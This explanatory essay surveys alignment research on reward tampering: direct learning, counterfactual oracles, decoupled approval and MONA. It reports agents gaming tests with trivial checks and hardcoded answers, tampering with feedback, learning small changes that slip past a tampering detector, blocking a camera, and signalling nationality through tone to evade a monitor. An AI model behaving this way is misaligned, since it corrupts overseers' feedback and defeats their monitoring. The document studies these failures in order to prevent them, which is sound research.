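An agent can also be uninfluenceable without a baseline if it treats the intended reward function as an unknown fact and feedback as evidence about it. Everitt and colleagues call this direct learning. The designers specify a prior, which is the probability of each possible intended function before any feedback, and a likelihood, which is the probability of each piece of feedback given the intended function, the state and what the agent has done. The agent combines the two with Bayes' rule and maximises the reward it then expects. When it compares plans, it has to account for what it would learn while carrying them out, because scoring every plan with its current best guess would make it TI-ignoring.

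On the rocks-and-diamonds board, a direct learner that trusts the user goes to the user as soon as possible and then collects the diamond. It learns nothing from a source it knows is untrustworthy.

All this depends on the likelihood, which the agent can't learn from data because it never observes the intended function. Suppose a user is equally likely to want rocks or diamonds, and the agent's likelihood gives users a 90% chance of naming the object they want, whatever the agent has done to them. If the agent badgers a user into saying "rocks", Bayes' rule raises its probability that the user wants rocks from 0.5 to 0.9. With a likelihood that accounted for badgering, the probability would stay at 0.5, because a badgered user says "rocks" whichever object they want.

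If the agent also predicts users with the faulty likelihood, it doesn't expect badgering to work and has no reason to plan it. But if it predicts users with a separate model that has learned how people respond to pressure, it can foresee that badgering would produce the answer "rocks", and the process becomes riggable.

A common choice of likelihood is Boltzmann rationality, which assumes people choose an option with a probability that rises exponentially with its value. Everitt and colleagues note that this doesn't describe feedback the agent has tampered with. It can also describe people poorly when nobody has tampered with them. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) found this in *AssistanceZero*, where they trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft. They used an assistance game, in which a person and an AI share a reward function that only the person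 knows at the start, with more than 10^400 possible goals.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of the human builder. The model that approximated Boltzmann rationality had a cross-entropy (a measure of prediction error) of 12.2 on the actions of people building alone. The best imitation model, fitted to 18 recorded sessions, had 1.9. They trained the final assistant with a model that combined imitation and planning. The assistant built about 26% of the goal structure and cut the simulated builder's actions from 245 to 179. Real participants rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human.

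Of the methods that have been trained, this is the closest to direct learning, and it shows that the approach can work with a very large number of possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that it also removes incentives to deceive, because reward depends on the true goal rather than on feedback. Their experiments measured helpfulness, not manipulation, and the assistant could only move around and place or break blocks, which gave it few ways to manipulate anyone.

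### What behaviour cannot reveal

Observing people more wouldn't supply the missing likelihood. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. For instance, someone who always picks the best option for R behaves exactly like someone who always picks the worst option for −R.

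Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because that second account is about as simple as the first. Some of the simplest accounts are absurd, such as one in which the person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way. Choosing between accounts requires assumptions about what counts as approximately rational behaviour or which reward functions are likely, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions.

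The same problem arises when an agent may have overridden someone's preferences. Suppose an agent changes a person so that they single-mindedly pursue a new goal. On one account, the person is rationally satisfying new preferences. On another, the old preferences are still the true ones and the agent has forced the person to act against them. Both accounts predict the same behaviour before and after the change.

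An agent can gain from this ambiguity even if it thinks the new goal probably wouldn't be the person's real preference. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.05 that it would be. Left alone, the person achieves 10 by their old preferences. After the change, they would achieve 9 by the old preferences and 100 by the new ones. The agent values the change at 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 9 = 13.55, which is more than 10, so it overrides the person. It gets this result by exploiting a hypothesis that its designers failed to rule out, without shifting its own probabilities.

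### Oracles whose answers nobody reads

An oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions, but its answers can still influence people. If it is rewarded for accuracy, it may choose a prediction that comes true because people read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a counterfactual oracle that earns reward only in occasional episodes when nobody reads its answer. In these "erasure" episodes, an automatic system hides the answer, waits for the outcome and scores the prediction. In every other episode, the oracle gets zero reward and shuts down before people read its answer.

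Let F be the quantity in question, o the oracle's answer, and I_E a variable that equals 1 in an erasure episode and 0 otherwise. A suitable reward is

−I_E (F − o)².

The oracle maximises this by giving the expected value of F in a world where nobody reads the answer. It gains nothing from an answer that would manipulate its readers, provided it can't manipulate the automatic system.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a forecast, the company's profit becomes 70% of what it would have been, plus 60% of the forecast. Take a company that would earn 6 if nobody read a forecast. The counterfactual oracle predicts 6, and once people read that, the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. An oracle rewarded for accuracy on published forecasts would instead predict 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. That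 forecast is perfectly accurate only because it raised the profit by 4.5.

In training, the network's error fell to zero in the erasure episodes but not in the others. Further training can't remove the remaining error, because the network already correctly predicts what happens when nobody reads its forecast. An investor who wants to know the profit once the forecast is published therefore gets the wrong number.

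The gap can be useful for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that someone who asks about future risks wants self-negating predictions, which people read and then prevent from coming true. The paper describes a variant in which erasure happens only in the model the oracle plans with.

The erasure design also limits what people can ask. The question "Will this treatment work?" is useful only if someone tests the treatment when an erasure occurs. People also can't put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first oracle could anticipate this and predict a world in which people have read the second one's answer.

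### Which baseline to use

A good baseline lets the overseer form and express a view while influencing that view as little as possible. If the agent does nothing, the overseer may not get a chance to express a view. On the rocks-and-diamonds board, an agent that stands still never visits the user, so the parameters keep their wrong initial values. A counterfactual agent with that baseline would predict a reward for rocks and collect them.

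The baseline doesn't have to be a good way to do the task. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a robot whose job is to give wristbands to adults at a concert and later serve drinks. It gets +1 for each drink served to someone with a wristband and −1 for each drink served to someone without one. It also loses 1 for asking for identification. A human checks one guest in a hundred, and the robot loses 1 if it wrongly gave or withheld a wristband. The robot gives everyone a wristband to serve more drinks.

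Armstrong and O'Rourke fix this by rewarding the robot for each drink according to whether the guest *would have had* a wristband if the robot always asked for identification. Always asking would be a poor policy, with an expected score of −1, but it would sort adults from minors perfectly. With this baseline, the robot gives wristbands and drinks only to guests it believes are adults.

In this example everyone agrees on which guests should get a wristband. With the two parents, asking the mother and asking the father are equally plausible baselines, and they can lead to different careers. The formal definitions don't favour either. (A do-nothing baseline causes a different problem when designers penalise departures from it, because an agent may then undo its own good effects. *overcoming clinginess in impact measures* discusses an agent that deflects an asteroid.)

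### Estimating what would have happened

An advantage of a counterfactual reward function over direct learning is that the agent can observe how users update reward functions. Everitt and colleagues argue that the agent can therefore learn to estimate the hypothetical updates, if the causes of updates are stable and work the same way in the actual and hypothetical worlds. Their pseudo-code still needs a prior over intended reward functions, and they warn that both approaches can require a lot of computation.

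Even unlimited data may not show what a particular overseer would have said without the agent's influence. Suppose half of all users approve a plan after an enthusiastic pitch, and half approve it after the neutral description that serves as the baseline. These rates fit a pitch that changes nobody's mind, but they also fit one that wins over everyone who would have refused and puts off everyone who would have approved. A user who approved after hearing the pitch would have approved anyway in the first case, but would have refused in the second.

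*Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) handles this kind of uncertainty by deriving bounds on counterfactual probabilities, which are 0 and 1 in the example. Further assumptions can narrow them. If we also assume that the pitch never puts anyone off, this user would have approved without it. The agent could instead use the average user's response, which a randomised trial can measure, but it would then ignore what it has learned about this user. The counterfactual oracle avoids the difficulty because its erasure episodes really happen, so it trains on outcomes from the same conditions it has to predict.

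### Corrections the baseline would not have produced

An overseer may object to something only after seeing the agent do it. If the agent would never have done it under the baseline, the hypothetical overseer would never have objected, so a counterfactual agent may ignore the real overseer's objection, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. A direct learner can make a similar mistake if a faulty likelihood leads it to treat a genuine correction as uninformative.

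Armstrong and O'Rourke state that the counterfactual is useless when people want an event to give them control over the agent in the actual world, which is a serious limitation for a method meant to keep an overseer in charge. Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers must settle a lot in advance.

Everitt and colleagues suggest an agent that uses an uninfluenceable learning process but is TI-ignoring about changes to that process. If the process causes trouble, the user can replace it with one that returns the currently installed reward function, and the agent has no reason to resist the replacement.

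Legitimate persuasion raises the same problem as late corrections. If the agent shows the overseer true and relevant evidence, and the overseer changes their mind, the counterfactual reward function doesn't change unless the baseline would have led to the same change of mind. The method doesn't penalise the agent for giving the evidence, but it ignores the overseer's better-informed opinion. A baseline that includes sharing evidence could fix this, but the designers would have to decide in advance which ways of sharing it are legitimate.

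### Interrogating the user

An uninfluenceable agent can still gain by getting the answer sooner, even though it can't gain by changing it. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates the user about their preferences. The definitions permit this because they restrict how actions affect what the agent expects to learn, not how it treats people while learning it.

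The concert robot example shows how a penalty for asking can hold such an agent back. A guest's appearance matches their age group two times in three. If a guest looks adult, serving a drink without asking is worth 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 on average. Asking first, and serving only adults, raises this to 2/3 before the penalty. The information is worth about 1/3, so with a penalty of 1 for asking, the robot never asks. With a penalty of 0.1, it would ask everyone. The designers have to set the penalty, and for an agent whose later decisions matter more than serving a drink, the information could be worth far more than any penalty they thought to set.

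## Asking for approval of an action other than the one taken

In decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy at each step, carries out one and asks the overseer about the other. Training uses only the overseer's approval of the action the agent asked about, which matches the action it carried out only by chance. Unlike a counterfactual reward function, this method doesn't need an estimate of what the overseer would have said if the agent had behaved differently.

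Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, developed the method at DeepMind. Their motivating example is again an assistant trained on user satisfaction. One way to stop its actions from influencing their own scores would be to describe every action to the user and get a score before acting, but the user would then have to answer before the agent could do anything at all. With decoupled approval, the answer can come afterwards. (Counterfactual oracles rely on a similar separation, since they train only on answers that nobody reads.)

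### Feedback that the agent can corrupt

Decoupling goes back to *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017). In the paper's model, each state has a true reward, and a corruption function turns it into the reward the agent observes. For example, a house robot might discover that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum reward.

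They proved that no agent can cope with this without assumptions about the corruption. For any world with true rewards between 0 and 1, there is another in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function is adjusted so that the robot observes the same numbers. The robot can't tell the two worlds apart, but whatever earns a high true reward in one earns a low true reward in the other. For example, it can't tell whether the shower reading is false and baking cakes is worthwhile, or the other way round. A policy's regret is the true reward it loses compared with the best possible policy. If any corruption is possible, the worst-case regret of every policy is at least half that of the worst policy.

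An ordinary reinforcement learning agent observes the reward of a state only while it is in that state, so it can't check an inflated reading against readings taken elsewhere. In decoupled reinforcement learning, the agent can also get readings about states it isn't in. If at most one state corrupts the readings taken there, and the agent can check the reward for baking cakes from three different states, at least two of the readings are correct and a majority vote gives the true reward. If up to q states corrupt readings, the agent needs readings from more than 2q states, or from one state known to be safe.

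This approach suits a sensor that fails only in certain places better than it suits an overseer, because an overseer whom the agent has persuaded in one place stays persuaded in others.

*REALab* (2020) introduced a more general model, the corrupt-feedback Markov decision process, along with a simulated environment for testing it. At each step the agent takes an action and submits a query k. The overseer's true feedback is δ(s, k), where s is the current state. The agent receives a possibly corrupted version that also depends on s′, the state its action leads to, so the action can change the feedback the agent receives.

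In decoupled approval, the query is itself an action, and δ(s, k) is how much the overseer approves of doing k in state s. The overseer is supposed to take the later consequences of k into account, so training can be myopic and ignore all later feedback. The guarantees also assume that corruption has the simple form

observed approval = δ(s, k) + c(s′).

The added amount c(s′) can be arbitrarily large and can depend on what the agent did, but it must be the same whichever action the overseer is judging. Uesato and colleagues call this additive, query-independent corruption. One example is a button that adds points to whatever score comes next.

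### The algorithm and its proof

The simplest version uses policy gradients, a family of methods that adjust a policy's parameters θ directly. Write π(k | s) for the probability that the policy gives to action k in state s. From some initial parameters, training repeats five steps:

1. Observe the current state s.
2. Draw an action a from the policy, and draw a query k from the same policy, independently of a.
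3. Carry out a, which leads to a new state s′.
4. Receive the observed approval of k, which is δ(s, k) + c(s′).
5. Change θ by α × (observed approval) × ∇ log π(k | s).

Here α is a small step size, and ∇ log π(k | s) is the direction of change in θ that makes k more likely. The more approval a query gets, the more its probability rises. Using a itself as the query in step 2 reduces the procedure to ordinary policy-gradient training on approval.

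To see what happens to the corruption, take the average update in state s and leave out α:

E[(δ(s, k) + c(s′)) ∇ log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c(s′)] × E[∇ log π(k | s)].

The last term is a product of two averages because s′ depends on a, and a is independent of k. The second of those averages is zero:

E[∇ log π(k | s)] = Σ π(k | s) ∇ log π(k | s) = Σ ∇π(k | s) = ∇1 = 0,

where the sums run over all possible queries. The probabilities always add up to 1, so no change in θ can make every action more likely at once. A bonus that goes equally to all queries therefore pushes the policy nowhere on average, and what remains is the update the agent would have received from uncorrupted approval. If the agent asks about the action it takes, the product no longer splits, because the actions that raise c(s′) are the ones that collect the bonus.

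The result holds for neural networks too, but it is about the average update. Each individual update still contains the corruption, which makes training noisier. The proof also doesn't guarantee that a neural network will reach the best policy, though clean feedback doesn't guarantee that either.

### Work or tamper

Uesato and colleagues include an example with two actions, which we can call "work" and "tamper". The overseer's true approval is 1 for work and 0 for tampering, but tampering adds 10 to whatever feedback follows. The observed approval depends on both draws:

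| Action taken | Action the overseer judges | Observed approval |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | 1 |
| Work | Tamper | 0 |
| Tamper | Work | 11 |
| Tamper | Tamper | 10 |

In ordinary training the two actions are always the same, so only the cases in the first and last rows occur. Tampering gets 10 and work gets 1, so training favours tampering by 9.

In decoupled training, all four rows occur. Let p be the current probability of tampering. A query about work gets 1 + 10p on average and a query about tampering gets 0 + 10p, so work is ahead by exactly 1 for every value of p. For example, an agent that tampers half the time gets averages of 6 and 5. Tampering inflates both averages by 5, but the difference between them is still correct, and the average update depends only on that difference.

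Uesato and colleagues ran this example 100 times from random starting points. The agent preferred work on more than 80% of the steps in 95 runs with decoupled policy gradients, and in none with plain approval, where the overseer judges the action taken. In the other five decoupled runs, the starting point was so unfavourable that the agent hardly ever tried anything but tampering. Uesato and colleagues also generated 1,000 random worlds with ten states and four actions each, in which the possible corruption was larger than the rewards. Decoupled policy gradients achieved at least 80% of the approver's own return in all of them, and plain approval did so in 35%.

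### Why Q-learning needs a correction

The Q-learning version keeps an estimate Q(s, k) of the approval for each action in each state. After a query, it moves that one estimate part of the way towards the observed approval:

Q(s, k) ← (1 − α) Q(s, k) + α × (observed approval).

The agent usually picks the action with the highest estimate and occasionally picks one at random. Drawing the action and the query independently is not enough.

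Suppose tampering has the higher estimate. The agent mostly tampers, so most of the approvals it sees are inflated. It mostly asks about tampering, but its occasional questions about work get inflated answers too, so the estimate for work slowly rises. When that estimate passes the one for tampering, the agent starts to work and to ask about work. The answers are no longer inflated, so the estimate for work falls back towards 1. The estimate for tampering stays high because the agent has almost stopped asking about it, so tampering soon has the higher estimate again.

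At any one step, the query is independent of the action. But over a whole run, both depend on the policy, which changes, so questions about tampering tend to come at times when the agent is tampering. This confounding gives the agent a reason to tamper, even though asking about tampering has no effect on the feedback.

The correction divides the step size by the probability of the query, so an action the agent rarely asks about gets a proportionally larger update when the agent does ask about it. On average, every estimate then moves the same fraction of the way toward δ(s, k) + c̄, where c̄ is the expected corruption at that step. Since c̄ is the same for all estimates, it cancels when the agent compares them. Uesato and colleagues proved that the difference between any two estimates converges to the difference in true approval. The proof covers agents that store a separate estimate for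 each state and action, not neural networks.

In the two-action example, the corrected version preferred work on more than 80% of the steps in 98 of 100 runs. The uncorrected version did so in 15 runs, and plain approval did so in none.

### When tampering changes approval of one thing

Now suppose tampering adds 10 only to the approval of tampering. A query about work always gets 1. A query about tampering gets 10 if the agent has just tampered and 0 otherwise, so it averages 10p, where p is the probability that the agent tampers. Training therefore reinforces tampering whenever 10p is greater than 1, which means the agent already tampers more than one time in ten.

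An agent that starts out tampering 5% of the time receives an average approval of 0.5 for tampering and learns to do it less. One that starts at 20% receives an average of 2 and learns to do it more, which raises the average further, until it always tampers. If the overseer truly prefers work by an amount g, and tampering raises its own approval by B, the threshold frequency above which the agent learns to tamper more is g/B. With g = 1, a boost of 1,000 would lower the threshold to one in a thousand. Decoupling still helps when tampering is rare, since ordinary training would reinforce it at any frequency.

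Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandising. They think the assumption that rules out these actions is too strong for many real settings. They suspect a weaker guarantee holds as long as the agent is unlikely to choose them, but they did not prove this.

Persuasion tends to break the assumption because an argument usually changes some opinions and leaves others alone. General flattery may come close to satisfying it, if a user in a good mood gives everything a slightly higher score. For example, an investment assistant might be able to send its overseer a pitch for a fund, buy the fund, or do nothing. The pitch adds 10 to the overseer's approval of buying and doesn't affect the other ratings. If the assistant sends the pitch three times in ten, the average approval of buying goes up by 3, and training pushes the assistant towards buying. The pitch itself isn't reinforced, but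 the assistant still learns from an opinion it created.

More generally, write c(a, k) for the amount that taking action a adds to the approval of k. The average observed approval of k is

δ(s, k) + Σ π(a | s) c(a, k), summed over actions a.

Decoupling cancels whatever part of the sum is the same for every k. The rest goes into training.

The method treats legitimate persuasion the same way. If the pitch is accurate and the fund is good, the overseer's new opinion of buying is better informed, and the assistant learns from it. The assistant would learn in the same way from an opinion produced by a misleading pitch. The method penalises neither pitch and cannot tell them apart, because good evidence is usually as specific as a bad argument.

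Language adds a difficulty, because asking for approval of a message can itself persuade the overseer. An overseer can judge a proposal to push a block without the block moving, but normally has to read a message to judge it. If a misleading message adds 10 to its own approval whenever the overseer reads it, a query about that message gets the extra 10 whether or not the agent has sent it to anyone. Decoupling then has no advantage over ordinary training. The agent could describe the message instead of showing it, but somebody would have to make sure the description was fair.

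Rating scales break the assumption more mildly. Tampering can't add 10 to every score on a five-point scale. Suppose the true scores are 4 for work and 3 for tampering, and the overseer gives everything a 5 after the agent tampers. If the agent tampers with probability p, the average gap in favour of work is 1 − p instead of 1. Work still scores higher on average, but the gap shrinks as tampering becomes more common and disappears if the agent always tampers.

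### Apples and blocks

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, where the agent moves around a simulated 3D world with a first-person view. In the main task, small apples worth 1 each lie in a large room. A large apple worth 10 is behind a door, which opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Collecting the large apple ends the episode, so the agent does best by gathering the small ones first.

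The feedback is stored in the same world, as the distance between two blocks. The agent can change the feedback it receives by pushing, carrying or throwing the blocks. Moving one block corrupts the feedback for the next step, and moving the other corrupts it for the rest of the episode.

The overseer was a neural network that the researchers had already trained on a version of the task with rewards the agent could not alter. It scored each queried action by how much better or worse that action was than the average action. The researchers included no penalty for tampering, reasoning that real overseers often won't recognise it. They counted an episode as tampered if the true and observed feedback differed by more than 10 at any point. The results are averages over two training runs with different random seeds, each measured over 5,000 episodes after training had settled.

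| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Plain approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning, no correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Plain approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reference agent with secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

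The return counts the apples actually collected, regardless of what the blocks showed. The standard agent spent its time on the blocks and collected almost no apples. The reference agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% rate gives a rough idea of how often an agent disturbs them by accident. The agent trained with decoupled policy gradients matched that rate.

Most of the improvement over standard training came without decoupling. Plain approval with policy gradients reduced tampering from 78% to 18%, and its return was about as high as the decoupled agent's. A myopic agent has no reason to seek out the blocks, because it gains nothing now from a chance to tamper later. The agent gathered apples until its route happened to pass a block, threw the block to get a high score, and went back to the apples. Decoupling removed this opportunistic tampering.

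The benefit of decoupling therefore depends on whether the agent encounters chances to tamper while doing its job. In a second REALab task, where the simulated overseer *had* learned to avoid tampering, plain and decoupled approval both led to tampering in 1% to 3% of episodes, compared with 68% for standard training. The situation of an assistant that talks to its overseer all day is closer to the first task, since each conversation gives it a chance to influence the person who rates it.

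REALab contained no human judges, language or persuasion. The agent could alter the record of the overseer's approval but not the overseer's judgments, because the network producing the scores was fixed. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that REALab may not satisfy their assumption exactly, so the results suggest that the method tolerates some violations. But a persuasive argument raises approval of one chosen action, which an agent would find hard to do with the blocks, because moving a block shifts the recorded score whichever action the network is judging.

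### Training against a tampering detector

For comparison, Uesato and colleagues tried the more obvious approach of detecting tampering and punishing it. They trained a neural network to recognise tampering from labelled examples, then trained a standard agent with a penalty that grew with the network's estimate of the probability of tampering. If the estimate went above 50%, the episode ended.

The detector at first caught every episode with tampering by a standard agent that was not in its training data. The agent that trained against the detector still ended up tampering in 84% of episodes, with a return of 1.2, and in 46% of episodes it tampered undetected. It had learned to make many small changes instead of one large one, and the detector had been trained only on examples of large changes.

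The 2015 paper on corrigibility predicted this weakness of penalties. When the researchers added the same detector to the reference agent, which gained nothing by tampering, tampering fell from 6% to 2% and the detector never cut an episode short. They conclude that detectors work best when combined with methods that remove the incentive to tamper. Developers can also keep a detector out of training and use it only to decide whether to release a system, so that the system can't learn the detector's gaps during training.

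### What the overseer has to supply

Decoupled approval is easy to compute. It adds one sampled action per step to a standard algorithm, plus the correction for Q-learning, and needs neither a baseline policy nor a model of the overseer. The overseer has the difficult task of judging the long-term value of actions that the agent mostly never takes.

The overseer can reject a harmful action without understanding the harm, which makes the job easier than it sounds. Rohin Shah, who reviewed the paper in the *Alignment Newsletter* while working at DeepMind, gives the example of an assistant that could rewrite the file containing its satisfaction scores. When the assistant asks about this, the user can withhold approval because rewriting a file doesn't help with the task, even without realising that it would corrupt the training.

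The amount of feedback needed is a bigger obstacle. The REALab agents trained for roughly 100 million steps, far more than people could judge. Uesato and colleagues note that other approval-based methods have learned a bowling game and simple Minecraft levels from less than 15 minutes of human feedback, though without decoupling. People also find it easier to judge a large step, such as going to a certain place, than a single motor command. But a large step gives the agent more room to tamper within one action, so a myopic agent would need decoupling more.

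Shah's main criticism is that the method can fail when tampering does permanent damage, which REALab avoided by putting the blocks back after every episode. An agent that learns by trial and error has to tamper a few times before it learns not to, and if its first attempt permanently overwrites the reward function, it has no clean feedback left to learn from. The same would be true if tampering permanently changed an overseer's views. Shah thinks the method is probably adequate where each act of tampering does little harm, and that a more advanced agent that reasons about its incentives might never try tampering.

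Six years later, nobody appears to have published a test of decoupled approval with human judges or a language model. A later method, myopic training on an overseer's forecasts of usefulness, keeps the approval and the short horizon but has the overseer judge the action the agent takes. Decoupling would be simple to test directly. A chatbot would draw two replies to each message, send one to the user, and have the user rate the other. Some of the available replies would need to flatter the user in general and others to argue for one particular conclusion, because in theory decoupling should work much better against the flattery.

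## Rewarding each step by the overseer's forecast instead of the outcome

Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) trains each action on its immediate reward plus the overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later. Later outcomes do not affect the training of that action. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed the method at Google DeepMind for agents whose plans people can't understand well enough to check. The overseer judges the action the agent actually takes, as in the plain approval method that removed most of the tampering in REALab.

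Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designer would reject if they understood it. Designers usually fix it by noticing the behaviour and changing the reward, but MONA is meant for cases where nobody notices the behaviour.

### The two objectives

Write r(s_i, a_i) for the immediate reward of taking action a_i in state s_i, and A(s_i, a_i) for the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. At step i, the two methods look for the action that maximises:

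- Ordinary training: r(s_i, a_i) + E[Σ γ^(j−i) r(s_j, a_j)], summed over all later steps j.
- MONA: r(s_i, a_i) + A(s_i, a_i).

As in Q-learning, γ is the discount on later rewards. In ordinary training, the agent learns to plan ahead from the rewards it later collects, but MONA relies on the overseer's foresight instead. In practice, the developers split each recorded run into one-step episodes, add the overseer's approval to each reward, and use a standard learning algorithm.

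Suppose an assistant writes a briefing and then proposes a budget, and the overseer scores both. An honest briefing gets 5, and so does the budget that follows it. A briefing that plays down the risks seems slightly odd to the overseer and gets 4, but it leaves them willing to give a careless budget 10. Ordinary training without a discount reinforces the slanted briefing, because the two scores add up to 14 rather than 10. MONA reinforces the honest briefing, because it counts only the briefing's own score. This works even if the overseer doesn't recognise the trick, as long as they like the slanted briefing a little less. If the slanted briefing reads so well that it gets 6, MONA reinforces it, as ordinary training does.

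Farquhar and colleagues call a reward hack multi-step if it requires at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. MONA targets only these hacks and does nothing about a single bad action that earns a high score, such as a reply that tells users what they want to hear.

### Which incentives remain

Farquhar and colleagues applied the path test for instrumental control incentives to both objectives. The test can prove that an incentive is absent, but a path shows only that one is possible. An ordinary agent choosing a_i may have an incentive to control the state its action produces, every later state, and the rewards at all of those steps, because paths run from the action through those states to the rewards. A MONA agent may have an incentive to control the state its action directly produces, the immediate reward and the approval. It has no incentive to control later states or rewards,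 because no path leads from them to the immediate reward or the approval.

Training therefore doesn't reinforce changing the overseer's mind now to get more lenient ratings later, but it does reinforce a message that makes the overseer overrate that message. The paper acknowledges that the agent can still gain by manipulating whoever supplies the approval.

This method rewards legitimate persuasion the same way it rewards manipulation. An agent that gives a sound explanation also receives whatever immediate approval the explanation produces. It receives no reward for helping the overseer judge better ten steps later, unless the overseer expects the explanation to help.

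### Writing tests and then passing them

Two of the paper's three experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on two-step tasks. Ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards and differed only in whether the second step's reward also trained the first step's action.

In the coding task, the agent reads a Python problem, writes ten tests for a solution, and then writes the solution. A fixed language model rates the tests for validity and correctness, but its instructions don't mention coverage. The solution's reward is the fraction of the agent's own tests that it passes, minus a penalty for length. The researchers used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation. The model was already good at such problems, so to leave room for improvement, the researchers told it in the prompt that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions.

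After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. On a list-sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already in order, then submitted code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. Across ten runs of each method, ordinary training scored higher on the tests the agents wrote, but MONA scored higher on good tests that the agents never saw.

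A trivial test can be correct, so it isn't obvious why MONA avoided them. In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (Filan, 2025), Lindner, a co-author of the MONA paper, said that the rating model probably had some preference for thorough tests despite its instructions. The team never ran a version that rewarded correctness alone. In that version, MONA would neither encourage nor discourage trivial tests, so the result would depend on the model's existing tendencies. The method can work with a weak overseer, but it works better if the overseer rates the first step of a bad plan at least slightly below an honest step.

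Some agents also cheated within a single step, by writing code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. MONA can't prevent this, and the researchers relied on the length penalty to discourage it.

### Hiding nationality from a monitor

In the loan task, the agent summarises an application and then accepts or rejects it using only the summary. A monitoring model reads the summary and penalises any hint of the applicant's nationality. The researchers generated the data so that all applicants who should get a loan are Welsh and the rest are English. Comparing income with expenses gives the right answer only 70% of the time. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

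The ordinary agent scored well above 0.4, with monitor penalties below 0.002 out of 1. To find out whether it was using nationality, the researchers changed only the nationality on each application. Its score fell sharply. The agent had learned to convey nationality through tone. When a teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113 was listed as Welsh, the agent's summary presented the figures neutrally. When the same teacher was listed as English, the agent wrote that the narrow margin "needs careful consideration". The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference to its score. Each method had five runs.

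The experiment shows that rewarding the final decision can produce hidden signals, but not that the monitor's penalty taught the ordinary agent to hide nationality. The researchers once reversed the sign of the penalty by accident, so that mentioning nationality earned reward, and the agent still conveyed it through tone. They suspect that the model was reluctant to mention nationality before training began.

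### A camera the agent can block

The third experiment is a small grid world in which the agent should push one box into a hole. The episode ends when a camera detects a box going in. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 per step, so it can do better by first blocking the camera's view with a box and then pushing two boxes in.

The researchers trained a separate policy to push in exactly one box, and based the approval on that policy's expected reward from each position. That policy would never take advantage of a blocked camera, so blocking the camera earned no extra approval. The MONA agent learned to push in one box.

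The researchers then let the agent optimise over more steps of actual reward before the approval took over, up to the full 50-step episode. Beyond a certain horizon, the agent began blocking the camera. When they made the task harder to exploit by requiring more boxes to block the view, the agent stayed safe over longer horizons.

They also added random errors to the approval. An agent with a less accurate overseer needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, which narrowed the range of horizons at which it did the task without cheating. Some range remained even with large errors, and Lindner recalled it as roughly 5 to 15 steps.

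Random errors are a mild test, as Lindner acknowledged, because they rarely favour a bad plan consistently. An overseer whom the agent has persuaded makes mistakes in a particular direction, and the grid world contains nothing like this.

Another run started with a neural network that already blocked the camera every time. MONA removed this behaviour in about as many training steps as it took to teach a new agent the task. This is good evidence that the method changes which behaviour training rewards, and doesn't just prevent the agent from discovering the exploit.

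### Forecasts that let the outcome back in

The theorem assumes that approval doesn't use the observed consequences of an action. Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of the loan task that violates this assumption. A frozen copy of the language model read each summary and made a decision, and the reward for that decision became the approval of the summary. The agent again learned to signal nationality through tone. In the causal diagram, the new approval had restored a path from the summary, through a later decision, to the agent's reward.

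This experiment is the closest in the paper to manipulating a person. The frozen model had no training in reading hidden signals, yet a slanted account of the facts still steered its decisions. An overseer who tries out an agent's advice and then approves whatever led to a good score could be steered in the same way.

Asking for a prediction instead of an observed result doesn't always solve this. Suppose the overseer sets up a prediction market on the agent's final reward. Traders may spot the signal in a loan summary and correctly predict a high score. The overseer then approves the summary without knowing why the traders were confident.

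Farquhar and colleagues proved that MONA finds an optimal policy if the approval equals the future reward an optimal agent would collect, and they offer this as evidence that the method can compete with ordinary training. But the policy is optimal for the reward as written, which leaves the same problem. If blocking a camera is the best way to earn that reward, training on a perfect forecast of it will teach the agent to block the camera.

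Filan said the danger comes from an overseer who foresees that a strange action will lead to high reward but not that it will do so in a bad way. An overseer who doesn't foresee the reward has no reason to approve the action, and one who also foresees how it will come about will object. In Filan's example, adapted from the AI researcher Richard Ngo, an AI system writes the opening of a book. The overseer expects the finished book to sell well, doesn't foresee that it will be propaganda, and approves the opening. Lindner agreed that this could happen but thought it unlikely when a person thinks the plan through, and more likely with a prediction market.

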